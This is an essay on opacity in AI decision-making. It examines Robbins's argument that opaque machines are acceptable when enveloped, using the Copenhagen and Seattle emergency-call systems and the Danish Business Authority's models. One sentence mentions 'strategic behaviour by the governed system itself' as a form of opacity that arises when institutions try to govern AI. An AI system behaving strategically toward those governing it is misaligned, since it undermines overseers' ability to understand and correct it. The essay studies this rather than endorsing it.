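# Opacity in AI decision-making: how far it is acceptable and whether it can be confined to a machine's internal process

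## What can be hidden about a machine that makes decisions?

In writing about artificial intelligence, opacity means that a person or group lacks knowledge about a system. It matters because banks, hospitals, courts and police forces act on the outputs of programs that few people, and in some cases nobody, can understand. For example, a bank's computer may reject a loan application, and the clerk who reports the decision cannot say which facts about the applicant led to it. People often call such a system a black box because they can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand what happens in between.

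That description conflates several kinds of ignorance. Someone may not know what data a company used to build the program, what the program can do, what it is for, or how it reaches an answer in a particular case. The company could answer some of these questions if asked, but it doesn't know the answers to others.

### A program that sorts photographs of moles

In *AI and the path to envelopment*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) uses an example that shows what can be hidden. A program takes a photograph of a mole (the input) and labels it malignant or benign (the output). The model is the mathematical rule that turns any input into an output.

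A programmer could write a rule by hand that calls a mole malignant if it is wider than six millimetres and has an irregular border. Anyone could read that rule and argue with it. In machine learning, developers instead collect many photographs that doctors have labelled, called the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match the doctors' labels.

The adjustment works on numbers. To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The model has numbers of its own, called weights, which it combines with the numbers in the photograph to give a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means "malignant". The weights start out random, so the early scores are worthless. For each labelled photograph the procedure measures the error, for instance as the square of the gap between the score and the right answer: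 a score of 0.3 for a mole that is in fact malignant gives an error of (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error $L$, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, the developers fix the weights and test the model on photographs they held back from training.

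The procedure for training a machine-learning system is well understood. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program it themselves. But nobody can read the result. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, explains that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that is learned. A developer can know everything about the first and next to nothing about the second.

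A developer can print every weight in the model, but learning that weight number 48,211 is 0.0173 explains nothing on its own, because its effect on the score depends on the other weights and on the photograph. In a deep neural network, which developers commonly use for images, the weights sit in layers, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the one before. These transformations are nonlinear, so the contribution of one pixel changes with the values of the others. No single weight has to represent a feature such as "irregular border". Duede and Davey say that nobody can survey the weights, even though they are open to inspection, and attribute this to the huge number of dimensions, the nonlinearity, and the partly random process that set the weights.

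Whether a person can read a model learned from data depends on the model's size and form. A procedure can learn a short chain of if-then questions, which a person can read as easily as the handwritten rule about six millimetres.

### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*, a starting point for many later writers, gives three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state keeps the workings to itself. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when they are given it. The third is the scale and form of learned models, which prevent even experts from understanding them. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, calls this third source "cognitive mismatch", after Burrell's remark that optimisation over very many dimensions does not fit the way people reason and find meaning.

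All three sources of opacity can affect one machine. The mole classifier may be a trade secret kept from rival firms, incomprehensible to the patient and poorly understood by its own developers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Burrell separated the sources because they call for different remedies. A disclosure order deals with secrecy but does little for a patient who cannot understand what the company discloses. An independent expert might help the patient, but neither the order nor the expert will turn a few million weights into a reason for the machine's decision. The paper also adds further forms of opacity that arise when institutions try to govern AI, including strategic behaviour by the governed system itself.

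### Opaque to whom?

The most widely used definition of opacity predates the current wave of machine learning and comes from the study of computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque (opaque with respect to knowledge) to a person at a given time if at least one of its epistemically relevant elements is unknown to that person at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. Which elements are relevant depends on the process, and one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

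Under this definition, one unknown element is enough to make a system opaque to someone, so almost everything is opaque to almost everyone, even a refrigerator. San Pedro therefore argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. A developer may know more about a model after studying it for a year, and two people may understand different amounts of it on the same day. Essential opacity is then a minimum level of ignorance that a person with human abilities can't get below.

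Humphreys also described simulations as too fast and too complex for any human to follow, and Creel objects to the claim about speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, but anyone competent can go through it afterwards. Duede and Davey give a good test case, the 1977 computer proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The program worked through 1,834 cases and ran for over a month, and no mathematician can check the whole proof by hand. But Appel and Haken knew what the program was doing at each point, because it followed a method they had written. A neural network trained to answer the same question might finish in a minute and never make a mistake, and nobody could say what method it had used to judge any of the cases. Creel therefore seems right that the mole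 classifier is set apart by the lack of a method anyone can state, rather than by its speed.

A process can be opaque to someone who has to act because there is too little time to examine it. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines a process as opaque when the responsible person cannot survey its steps in time for the decision at hand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that if a company retrains its model every few weeks or months, a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it. Such a model is opaque in practice, even if an expert with unlimited time could work out how it operates.

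These definitions all make opacity depend on the observer as well as the machine. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, says so outright, treating opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system, and distinguishes three levels of it:

- **Shallow opacity.** The affected person does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution that runs it does know or could find out. A bank tells a customer that "the system has decided" and leaves it there. Müller regards this as a matter of power.
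- **Standard opacity.** The experts do not know either. Creel's example comes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose software throws away all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions that the detectors register each second. Physicists there considered handing the choice to deep learning, and some of them called the prospect "a nightmare", because they would no longer be able to check why the software kept one collision and discarded another.
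- **Deep opacity.** No expert could know, even with the best efforts. Müller's case is a large set of personal data. Nobody can say what it might reveal about a person once somebody combines it with another set, or applies a method that does not exist yet.

Müller's deep opacity differs from the mole classifier's in what is hidden as well as in depth. A developer who cannot read the classifier's weights does not know the steps from input to output, while an analyst who cannot say what a body of data will reveal does not know the possible *results*. Müller's levels distinguish cases by who lacks the knowledge and whether anyone could obtain it, but not by what is unknown.

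### How, what, where and why

Robbins classifies opacity by what is hidden. A person might not know *how* a machine gets from an input to an output, meaning the steps or considerations involved. The mole classifier is opaque to everyone in this way. A person might also not know *what*, *where* or *why*, and Robbins gives each of these words a specific meaning.

A machine's training data, possible inputs and possible outputs can all be hidden. For Robbins, an input is everything the machine takes in at once. A device that advises its owner whether to wear a rain jacket might combine a thermometer reading, a weather feed and a spoken remark about going out, and all three together are the input. Knowing that the device has a microphone is not enough to know its possible inputs.

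"Where" refers to the machine's boundaries, the physical or virtual limits on the situations it can encounter. A robot vacuum cleaner stays on one floor of a home, and its owner can walk round that floor and check for possible problems. A robot that guided blind people through a city would have no such limits.

"Why" is the machine's function, the task people intend it to perform. A machine's function can be the same as its output, as with the jacket adviser, but the two often differ. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, while its outputs are all the turns, swerves and stops along the way.

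Robbins's scheme uses "why" for a program's purpose and "how" for the considerations that led to a particular decision. This use of "why" is easy to misunderstand. A customer who asks why their card application failed is, as Müller observes, asking for a justification, meaning reasons that would show the refusal to be right. In Robbins's scheme, the bank can answer the "why" completely by saying that the program exists to estimate which applicants will repay, without explaining the refusal.

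Robbins contrasts the mole classifier with the Amazon Echo, a loudspeaker with a voice-operated assistant called Alexa. In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, learned that her Echo had recorded a conversation at home and sent it to one of her husband's employees in Seattle. According to CBS News (2018), in *Amazon*, the couple had been talking about hardwood floors, and had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security system. The employee rang to warn them that someone might have hacked their devices.

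*Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation* (Pullen, 2018) gives the company's account of the incident, in which the device misinterpreted speech four times in a row. It woke up when it registered a word in the background as "Alexa", then interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who the message was for and matched part of the conversation to a name in the contact list. It then asked aloud whether the name was correct and interpreted something else it heard as "right". Amazon called this chain of events unlikely and promised to look for ways to make it even less likely.

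Set side by side, the two machines look like this:

| | Mole classifier | Amazon Echo in 2018, to its owner |
|---|---|---|
| **How:** steps from input to output | Unknown, even to its developers | Unknown |
| **What:** training data | Photographs of moles | Unknown |
| **What:** inputs | A photograph of a mole | Any sound in the room, in any combination |
| **What:** outputs | "Malignant" or "benign" | A long list that changes with software updates |
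| **Why:** function | To classify moles | To assist, with no stated limit |
| **Where:** boundaries | Photographs of moles that clinic staff submit | None apparent: an internet connection, with access to contacts and email |

The contrast is real, but the table makes the mole classifier look a little better than it is. "Photographs of moles" is an incomplete description of the training data. Robbins reports that developers trained programs of this type mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients and that the programs do poorly on darker skin, which a doctor would need to know. The boundary on inputs also depends partly on the clinic. An image model will usually return one of its labels for any picture, even one of a banana, so the boundary holds only while people keep unsuitable pictures out.

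Much of the ignorance in the Echo's column is the owner's alone. Amazon's engineers could presumably have listed the commands that the device accepted, so that part of the opacity would be shallow in Müller's sense. Robbins thinks that even Amazon did not understand which combination of sounds set off the message, and the company's statement does not identify them. Without any explanation of speech recognition, a plain warning that the device could send recordings to their contacts on a voice command, with no button to press, would have told the family most of what they needed to decide where to put it or whether to have it at all. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat might well have needed to know more.

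Robbins uses the distinction to argue for accepting machines that are opaque only about how they reach their decisions. This argument raises two questions. The first, which is moral and practical, is whether that opacity is acceptable if people know a machine's training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries. The second is whether anyone can know all of those things without knowing how the machine decides. Someone who cannot read the mole classifier's rule can easily know that it has two possible outputs, but it is much harder for them to know which moles will get which label, including moles unlike any in the training data.

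## Which facts about an opaque machine are said to make it acceptable?

Robbins's argument for accepting opaque machines begins with the robotics term "envelope", which means the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. Engineers who know a welding arm's reach can clear that space of everything except the workpiece, so the arm needs very little ability to perceive or adapt. Luciano Floridi argued in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011) that people had been enveloping the world in this way for decades, first inside factories and then almost everywhere. In his account, drones and driverless vehicles get around more easily because their surroundings have become better suited to limited machines, not because the machines have become genuinely intelligent.

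The dishwasher is Floridi's example of a robot that comes with its envelope. It is a closed box whose racks hold the plates where the water can reach them, and it works without being able to recognise a plate. Robbins compares it with a humanoid robot that washes up at the sink. That robot would have to tell a plate from a tablet computer and avoid scrubbing a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush, while sharing the kitchen with people. Its task would also be vague, since "wash the dishes" might include collecting cups from the bedrooms or sweeping up a broken glass.

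Floridi uses envelopes to explain why machines with limited abilities succeed. Robbins makes them a condition for a machine to be *acceptable*, which is different from succeeding. A welding arm in a cleared space may make perfect welds and still hit a worker who walks in. Engineers can make the arm succeed by keeping out whatever would disrupt its work, but to make it acceptable they must also keep out whatever it could hurt. A dishwasher's door does both, which makes the example persuasive, but other machines may need two different barriers.

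Robbins supports the step with a dilemma. If people know too little about a machine to build an envelope, they cannot prevent it from doing harm. If they know what envelope it needs but find it too expensive or impractical, they release the machine knowing that it will do harm. He puts digital assistants in the first group and driverless cars in the second, and thinks that nobody should accept either. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a machine without an envelope does less harm than whatever it replaces. Robbins mentions Elon Musk's claim that opponents of driverless cars are "killing people", but treats it as a complaint about stifled innovation. He replies that plenty of other AI could still thrive, which doesn't address whether driverless cars would do less harm than human drivers.

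### The argument in steps

Robbins does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some opaque machines do valuable work, and they do it well partly because they do not rely on reasons that people can put into words.
2. A rule that every machine must explain its decisions would therefore sacrifice real benefits.
3. An opaque machine is unacceptable when its operation could do unacceptable harm, including invasions of privacy, financial loss and restrictions on people's autonomy as well as physical injury.
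4. People can prevent such harm by enveloping the machine, which means restricting it to a setting where its limited abilities are enough and its errors do no unacceptable harm.
5. To build the envelope, they need to know the machine's training data, inputs, boundaries, function and outputs.
6. They do not need to know how the machine gets from an input to an output.
7. So an opaque machine is acceptable if it is enveloped, and a machine that nobody can envelop is unacceptable.

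The third premise covers only harm that results from how the AI functions. If Amazon misused the recordings that its Echo speakers collect, the company would be at fault, and Robbins sets such cases aside. The argument depends most on the sixth premise, because without it the search for an envelope would bring back the demand for an explanation.

### What each fact is for

Training data matter because two programs with identical code can behave very differently after training on different examples. A face-recognition system that has learned only from pictures of old white men will do badly on young black women. Robbins thinks a buyer should at least learn how many faces the developers used, with a breakdown by age, sex and ethnicity. A buyer who sees that a group is missing can test the system on that group first, or not use it on them at all. If a crime-prediction program has learned from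 records biased against African Americans, Robbins wants the police to stop using it and the developers to correct the data if they can.

A machine's boundaries determine which inputs it can receive. AlphaGo is expected to play only the board game Go, and its input is a position of black and white stones. Its users can therefore describe every situation it will be used in, although there are too many to list.

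A machine's function gives people something to test it against, so it has to be precise. If someone defined AlphaGo's function as "not letting the opponent win", messing up the board would count as a success. Robbins excludes general AI from his account partly because a machine meant for many tasks has no precise function. He also says it would be unethical to use a mole classifier outside a testing environment while nobody knows how often it is right. This amounts to a sixth requirement, a measured success rate, which is not in his list of five.

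Outputs are everything a machine can do, including things its makers hope it will never do. If a car can travel at 200 miles an hour, that speed is one of its possible outputs. Robbins's most extreme example is a machine that can fire bullets. He thinks such a machine may be acceptable if its only input is a user's command to shoot and it stays inside a bulletproof room.

The bullet example and his jacket adviser both show that the facts have to be judged together. In a more elaborate version of the adviser, a phone app takes in weather data, spoken commands, pictures of the user's face and feedback on its earlier advice, and can fetch more data from anywhere. Its inputs are unlimited, but it can only answer "jacket" or "no jacket", so the worst that normally happens is that someone gets wet.

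### When nobody can foresee the inputs

Robbins generalises this into a trade-off. If a machine may encounter situations nobody has foreseen, its outputs must be such that this doesn't matter. He imagines AlphaGo receiving live video from security cameras all over the world. The video would probably not help it win, but AlphaGo would still produce only legal Go moves.

The rule can be written as a formula. Let $B$ be the set of inputs that can occur within the machine's boundaries and $Y$ the set of its possible outputs. Let $H(x,y)$ be the harm that follows if the machine responds to input $x$ with output $y$, and $t$ the most harm that people are willing to tolerate. The machine is safe to use if

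$$H(x,y) \le t \quad \text{for every } x \in B \text{ and every } y \in Y.$$

The formula does not include the model itself, the mapping from $x$ to $y$. Someone who doesn't know which output the machine will give has to assume that any input could produce any output. The formula therefore requires even the worst pairing to be tolerable. When $B$ has no limits, every output has to be harmless in every situation. This is the clearest case in which the sixth premise is true. AlphaGo and the jacket adviser meet this requirement, so nobody needs to understand how they work.

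But the mole classifier fails, because it could pair a malignant mole with the output "benign", which could lead to a patient's death. This pairing remains possible even if doctors restrict the inputs to photographs of moles and the outputs to two words. If the classifier is acceptable, it is because the pairing is rare, and only tests on moles like those it will be used on can establish that. Robbins calls both machines enveloped, but AlphaGo is acceptable because its errors do no harm, while people accept the mole classifier because its errors, though seriously harmful, are rare.

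Robbins's example of an unacceptable machine is a robot that looks at and talks to patients arriving at a hospital, then decides their place in the queue. So much could happen in a waiting room that nobody could foresee every way the robot might go wrong, and a patient whose illness it underestimated could die. Robbins concedes that the robot might do less harm than human staff, but thinks it next to impossible to show this by experiment, especially before anyone uses the robot.

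### A machine that monitors emergency calls

Robbins's most detailed example is a program from the Danish company Corti (he spells it "Cortis"). It processes the sound of emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher who answers if it detects signs of cardiac arrest. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops beating, so somebody else has to make the call and start chest compressions at once. According to the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018), dispatchers in Copenhagen recognised about 73% of cardiac arrests over the phone, whereas Corti's program could detect 95%.

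The program either gives an alert or doesn't, and the patient either has a cardiac arrest or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A correct alert may help to save a life. A false alert may send out an unneeded ambulance, but Robbins thinks that people who know about this risk can decide whether it is worth taking. If the program correctly gives no alert, the call goes on as usual. The worst outcome is that the program misses a real cardiac arrest, but Robbins argues that the consequences are then the same as if the program had not been used. He concludes that the program is acceptable and that nobody needs to know how it reaches its answers.

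Robbins's comparison with the patient-sorting robot is less clear than he suggests. Live telephone audio can contain anything frightened people say, in any language and with any background noise. It is hard to see why that is a narrower input than what a robot would see and hear in a waiting room. The robot's output, an ordering of patients, is also simple. The difference is that a dispatcher still handles every call, and Corti's program only adds a warning. Robbins's favourable verdict therefore depends on the assumption that the dispatcher will respond to alerts and carry on as before when there are none.

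### What happened in Copenhagen

A trial of the system was already under way when Robbins published his article in 2019. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which tested the system on live calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far in the call. Once this probability passed a set threshold, the researchers assigned the call at random to one of two groups. In the intervention group an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while in the control group the software only recorded when the alert would have appeared.

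The service received 226,130 calls in that time, but the model processed only 169,049 because its servers were too small for the load. It suspected a cardiac arrest in 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of them. They then removed the false alerts, along with some other calls, such as those in which someone had already begun resuscitation. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests:

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
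|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant (for recognition, P = 0.15). The trial was designed to detect a gap of ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. A rough calculation from the counts in the first row gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes a ten-point improvement.

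Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of the cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. In the randomised calls, the model detected cardiac arrest in 54 patients whose dispatchers never recognised it, and in 22 of those cases the alert was on the dispatcher's screen. So Robbins's first outcome, the correct alert that helps to save a life, requires the machine to be right and the dispatcher to act on the alert. Someone who knows only the machine's inputs and outputs can't predict whether the dispatcher will act.

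Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, think that opacity may have been part of the problem. The alert did not show which part of the conversation had triggered it or how confident the model was, so a dispatcher who disagreed with it could only obey or ignore it, not use it to make a better-informed decision. The paper concludes that without explanations the system hardly counts as decision *support*, because dispatchers are expected to hand over much of the decision while remaining responsible for the result. If that is right, opacity about how the machine works changes what the machine can be used for, and Robbins cannot treat its function as a separate, settled fact.

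This diagnosis can be doubted. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts. The dispatchers could also do more than obey or ignore an alert. Amann and colleagues themselves report that the protocol told dispatchers to respond by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. A dispatcher can do that without knowing why the model raised the alert, and the answers are direct evidence of whether the alert is right.

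False alerts could explain the dispatchers' behaviour without any appeal to opacity. Only about 0.66% of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest, and the model wrongly gave an alert in 2.6% of the others. The share of alerts that were correct was therefore

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.0066}{0.85 \times 0.0066 + 0.026 \times 0.9934} \approx 0.18,$$

or fewer than one in five. When dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. Someone who has seen several false alerts in a row has a reason to pay less attention to the next one, even if the machine explains itself beautifully. Robbins includes false alerts among his four outcomes but gives no numbers, and it was the numbers that mattered here. Nobody could have worked them out from the five facts.

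False alerts also affect people who are not on the call. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, the service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) notes that this could delay help for other patients who need it more. Recognising 54 more cardiac arrests may justify this increase, but to judge that, the service would have to consider its whole ambulance fleet, whereas Robbins considers one call at a time.

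Robbins's fourth outcome remains untested. He treats it as a matter of logic that when the program misses a cardiac arrest, the call goes exactly as it would have without the program. He may be right, but only an experiment could settle this, because a dispatcher who has come to expect a warning might take its absence as reassurance and ask fewer questions. The trial could not detect such an effect, because the researchers randomised only calls in which the model had suspected a cardiac arrest. About 167 of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests among the calls the model processed produced no alert, and there was no comparison group for those. The same dispatchers also handled both trial groups and, unless an alert appeared, did not know whether the model was running, so even the control group did not represent a service without the program.

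The trial does undermine another of Robbins's claims, since a patient-sorting robot's accuracy would be much easier to measure than he supposes. Because the alerts were suppressed, the researchers could compare the model with dispatchers who could not see its output, without affecting how anyone handled the call. A hospital could test the robot in much the same way, by recording its rankings while nurses decided the order. This would not reveal how staff would behave once they could see the rankings.

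### The facts about Corti's program

Robbins lists the program's function, inputs and outputs but not its training data, which Zicari and colleagues describe. The company trained and tested the model on recordings of emergency calls that Copenhagen had received in 2014, using speech recognition for Danish. When a caller spoke English, the software tried to match the speech to Danish words. The model often worked anyway, but nobody could explain why it failed on particular calls. Dispatchers had an advantage on these calls because they understood some other languages. Robbins's theory handles this well, because he asks for the training data so that people can spot such gaps. A dispatcher who knows that the model learned from Danish calls knows not to rely on it when the caller speaks English.

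Another episode supports him. An earlier version of the system processed background noise, partly to detect the gasping that often accompanies a cardiac arrest, but passing buses and scraping chairs set it off. The developers restricted the model to spoken words, without trying to make it explainable. This reduced false alerts, although it also removed some sounds that had been good signs of a cardiac arrest. The change is an example of envelopment by narrowing the inputs.

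Copenhagen put the system into use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results were published. Evidence on such systems is still limited. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* included only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and sending help.

### The same technology with another function

In December 2023, Seattle's fire department began using Corti's technology for a different purpose, to identify callers with minor problems (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*). When the program detects such a call, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a line staffed by nurses. The line is exempt from the department's usual standards for how fast an ambulance must arrive, and some callers wait for hours. In 2022, before the prompts began, one woman on the nurse line waited more than ten hours for an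 ambulance and was later found dead in her home.

The program's inputs are still emergency calls, and its output is still a message on a screen or nothing. But the four outcomes now look different:

| | Copenhagen: "possible cardiac arrest" | Seattle: "suitable for the nurse line" |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct alert** | Resuscitation may begin sooner | An ambulance stays free for someone else |
| **False alert** | An ambulance may go out needlessly | Someone who needs an ambulance may wait for hours |
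| **Correct silence** | The call goes on as usual | The call goes on as usual |
| **Mistaken silence** | Robbins: the same as without the machine | A minor problem takes up an ambulance |

Robbins could say that the Copenhagen machine leaves the patient no worse off, because the worst outcome there occurs when it does nothing. He could not say this of the Seattle machine, whose worst outcome occurs when it acts. This supports his view that the function has to be known, since the inputs and the form of the output would not reveal the difference.

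Seattle's dispatchers also seem to have responded to the prompts, although they can ignore them without penalty. Calls sent to the nurse line rose by 32% after the prompts were introduced. There was no control group, so other causes may have contributed, but the increase makes it risky to assume that advisory messages don't affect human decisions. The department's medical director had hoped that dispatchers would also use the nurse line more consistently, but they did not.

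Robbins says that the five facts must be known to "us", meaning consumers, policymakers, lawyers and academics. The fire department knew that the program had a new function, but it told neither callers nor the public, and it had no measurements of whether patients were better or worse off. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported that the city council began to question the program only in September 2026. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) describes a 2019 memo that warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and says the department did not address it. An operator may be able to build an envelope using facts that only it knows, but nobody else can then check whether the envelope exists.

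### A part or the whole machine?

Robbins raises an objection he finds difficult to resolve. Modern machines often contain several algorithms, and it is unclear which of them has to be enveloped. A driverless car might include a camera and a program that counts the people inside. The program seems harmless and has a clear function and clear inputs and outputs, but the car as a whole has none of these advantages.

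His answer depends on who the user is. A passenger experiences the turns and the braking, so the passenger should judge the whole car. The manufacturer uses the passenger counter as a component, so it should know the five facts about that component. Both the parts and the whole therefore need envelopes. This is sensible, but it leaves the harder problem of how the parts relate to the whole. Corti's program in Copenhagen uses two models in sequence, one that turns sound into text and one that searches the text for signs of cardiac arrest. Each has a clear description. The trouble with English callers arises because the first model turns English speech into Danish-looking text and passes it to the second. An engineer who checked the second model on correct transcripts would never find this problem.

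If the user's experience decides what counts as the machine, the dispatcher is part of it too. A person who calls for an ambulance never sees the program's alert. The caller receives the dispatcher's instructions and, some minutes later, the ambulance. From the caller's side, the machine to evaluate is therefore the dispatcher and the program working together, which is what the Copenhagen trial measured. Robbins's own criterion thus leads to a larger machine than the program he evaluates, and because that machine includes a person, it does not have a ready list of possible outputs.

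### Necessary, sufficient or only a first step?

Robbins writes that all five facts "must be known to us", yet his examples show that people can sometimes do without several of them. He describes a machine with spinning blades and swinging hammers whose inputs and training data are unknown. It would still be acceptable in the closed arena of *Robot Wars*, a television show in which robots fight each other. Knowing what the machine can do and that it cannot get out is enough. The five facts are better understood as things to investigate, and a firm answer on one reduces the need for the others.

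It is harder to say whether these facts are sufficient, because Robbins seems to give two answers. He states early on that opaque algorithms are acceptable when enveloped, and later that envelopment is not enough. He also warns that knowledge alone does not prevent harm, since people who know what a chainsaw does still have to keep it out of the nursery. On the most charitable reading, an envelope removes only the objection that nobody can follow the machine's decisions. On this reading, the seventh step of the argument claims too much, and "acceptable" should mean "acceptable as far as opacity is concerned".

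The limits Robbins acknowledges in his argument are consistent with that reading. A machine built to create a deadly virus would be unacceptable because of its purpose, even if its inputs and outputs were perfectly clear. An enveloped machine may also be very bad at its job. His argument also leaves out wider effects on society. He gives the example of guns, which people understand and control but which still lead to many deaths because they make killing so easy.

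Robbins also accepts that an envelope can itself be harmful. Floridi had warned that people might have to adapt to their machines because the machines wouldn't work otherwise. Robbins imagines roads rebuilt for driverless cars while people who can't afford one are left with crumbling streets, and machines that detect people only through implanted sensors and so miss anyone who refuses the implant. He therefore wants people to know what envelope a machine would need before they release it, so that they can still decide it isn't worth it.

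Robbins's five conditions do not account for one of his own verdicts. He says that it is unacceptable for an algorithm to refuse someone a loan without explanation, because the refusal can seriously affect that person's life. Yet a bank could easily meet all five conditions. The training data are past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The input is a completed application, and the boundaries are the applications that the bank receives. The function is to predict repayment, and the outputs are "approve" and "refuse". In these respects the loan model is at least as well defined as the mole classifier. The seriousness of the consequences cannot explain why he treats the two cases differently, since he agrees that a cancer diagnosis significantly affects a patient and still asks for no explanation there.

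To avoid this problem, Robbins suggests asking which decisions opaque algorithms may make at all, rather than how they can explain themselves. He could then exclude loan decisions, along with prison sentences and no-fly lists, which he says also seem to require reasons. This would be another restriction on a machine's function, like the ban on making viruses. But making a virus is bad whatever the method, whereas deciding who gets a loan is not wrong in itself. Robbins objects to the loan model only because nobody can say how it reached its decision. The argument therefore needs a further premise about when people are owed reasons, which the five facts cannot supply.

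## Have opaque systems been kept within known limits in practice?

Most of the machines Robbins discusses are hypothetical or described only briefly, so his argument does not show whether anyone can build and maintain an envelope. A Danish government agency has tried to do so with office software, where a person can overrule the machine before a decision takes effect. Driverless taxis are a harder test, because nobody can review a car's decision to brake before it brakes.

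### Limits at the Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority, an agency with about 700 employees, keeps the country's register of companies and checks the documents they file. In 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab to cope with the growing volume. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied eight of the lab's projects. They interviewed its data scientists and the case workers who handle the filings between August 2018 and October 2020, and also used internal documents and field diaries that one of the researchers had kept at the agency since September 2017. The staff had not set out to apply Robbins's theory, and the researchers adopted it partway through their analysis, when they noticed that the agency was restricting its models more than explaining them.

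The Signature project checks whether a company's founding document is signed. A neural network takes an image of the document and estimates the probability that it has a handwritten signature, a digital one or none. When an outside evaluator gave the network a picture of a wooden toy animal, it classified the picture as a signed document. Its training data contained only black-and-white documents, and it had no output for images that weren't documents. The lab added a filter that rejects such images before they reach the network.

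Nobody had to find out what the network had detected in the toy, which supports Robbins's claim that people can limit a machine without knowing how it works. But the staff already knew the training data and the possible outputs, and an outsider's test was still needed to expose the gap. The filter can also make mistakes, because it has to distinguish documents from other things.

The agency does not let its models learn while in use. Each model stays fixed until staff retrain it, so the version they tested is the version that handles real filings. But a fixed model goes out of date. One case worker recalled a wave of fraud among bakeries and said it no longer made sense to look for bakeries, because the same businesses were now selling flowers or making computers. Data scientists and case workers therefore meet regularly to decide when a model needs new training data.

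Controlling the inputs sometimes meant altering them. The ID Verification project uses PassportEye, a ready-made program that reads the machine-readable text on identity documents. People sent in photographs taken in any light and against any background, and the results were poor. The lab found the program sensitive to the angle of the photograph, so it added a step that rotates each image back and forth until the reading is more reliable. The data scientist who described the problem called it one of the risks of importing software instead of writing it.

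Most of the models produce a probability, and a threshold determines what happens next. If the threshold for suspected fraud is 0.7, for example, the system flags every company that scores 0.7 or more. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch more fraud but waste more time on honest companies. For some models, the lab suggests a threshold that case workers can change. They can also mute a model. They muted one whose output was of no use to them, and the lab took it down and retrained it.

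A case worker verifies every decision that a customer-facing model suggests, and Asatiani and colleagues call this check the final boundary. They found no discussion of limits on the models' functions, and think this is because the law already fixes what each system is for. One of their interviews suggests otherwise, since the lab's leader said that using data on individuals' incomes, which are secret in Denmark, called for extra governance to keep a model within the agency's original intentions.

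### Why a neural network could look for signatures

One of the data scientists imagined a customer calling to ask why the agency had rejected a document. The case worker can reply that they have looked at it and it isn't signed, without having to explain that the neural network flagged it because of "a variable 644 in the corner". The law requires a signature and anyone can see whether the page has one, so the network only speeds up the search.

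Its opacity is tolerable because a person can check the output without using the model. The agency's other projects vary a good deal in how far this is possible. The last column of the table below is inferred from each task, and the other columns follow Asatiani and colleagues.

| Project | Output | Model | How a person could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Probability that a document is signed | Neural network | Look at the page |
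| ID Verification | Text from an identity document | PassportEye | Compare it with the picture |
| Sector Code | Probability of each industry code | Neural network | Read the company's description of its work |
| Company Registration | Probability of fraud | Boosted decision trees | Investigate the company |
| Bankruptcy | Probability of bankruptcy | Boosted decision trees | Wait and see |

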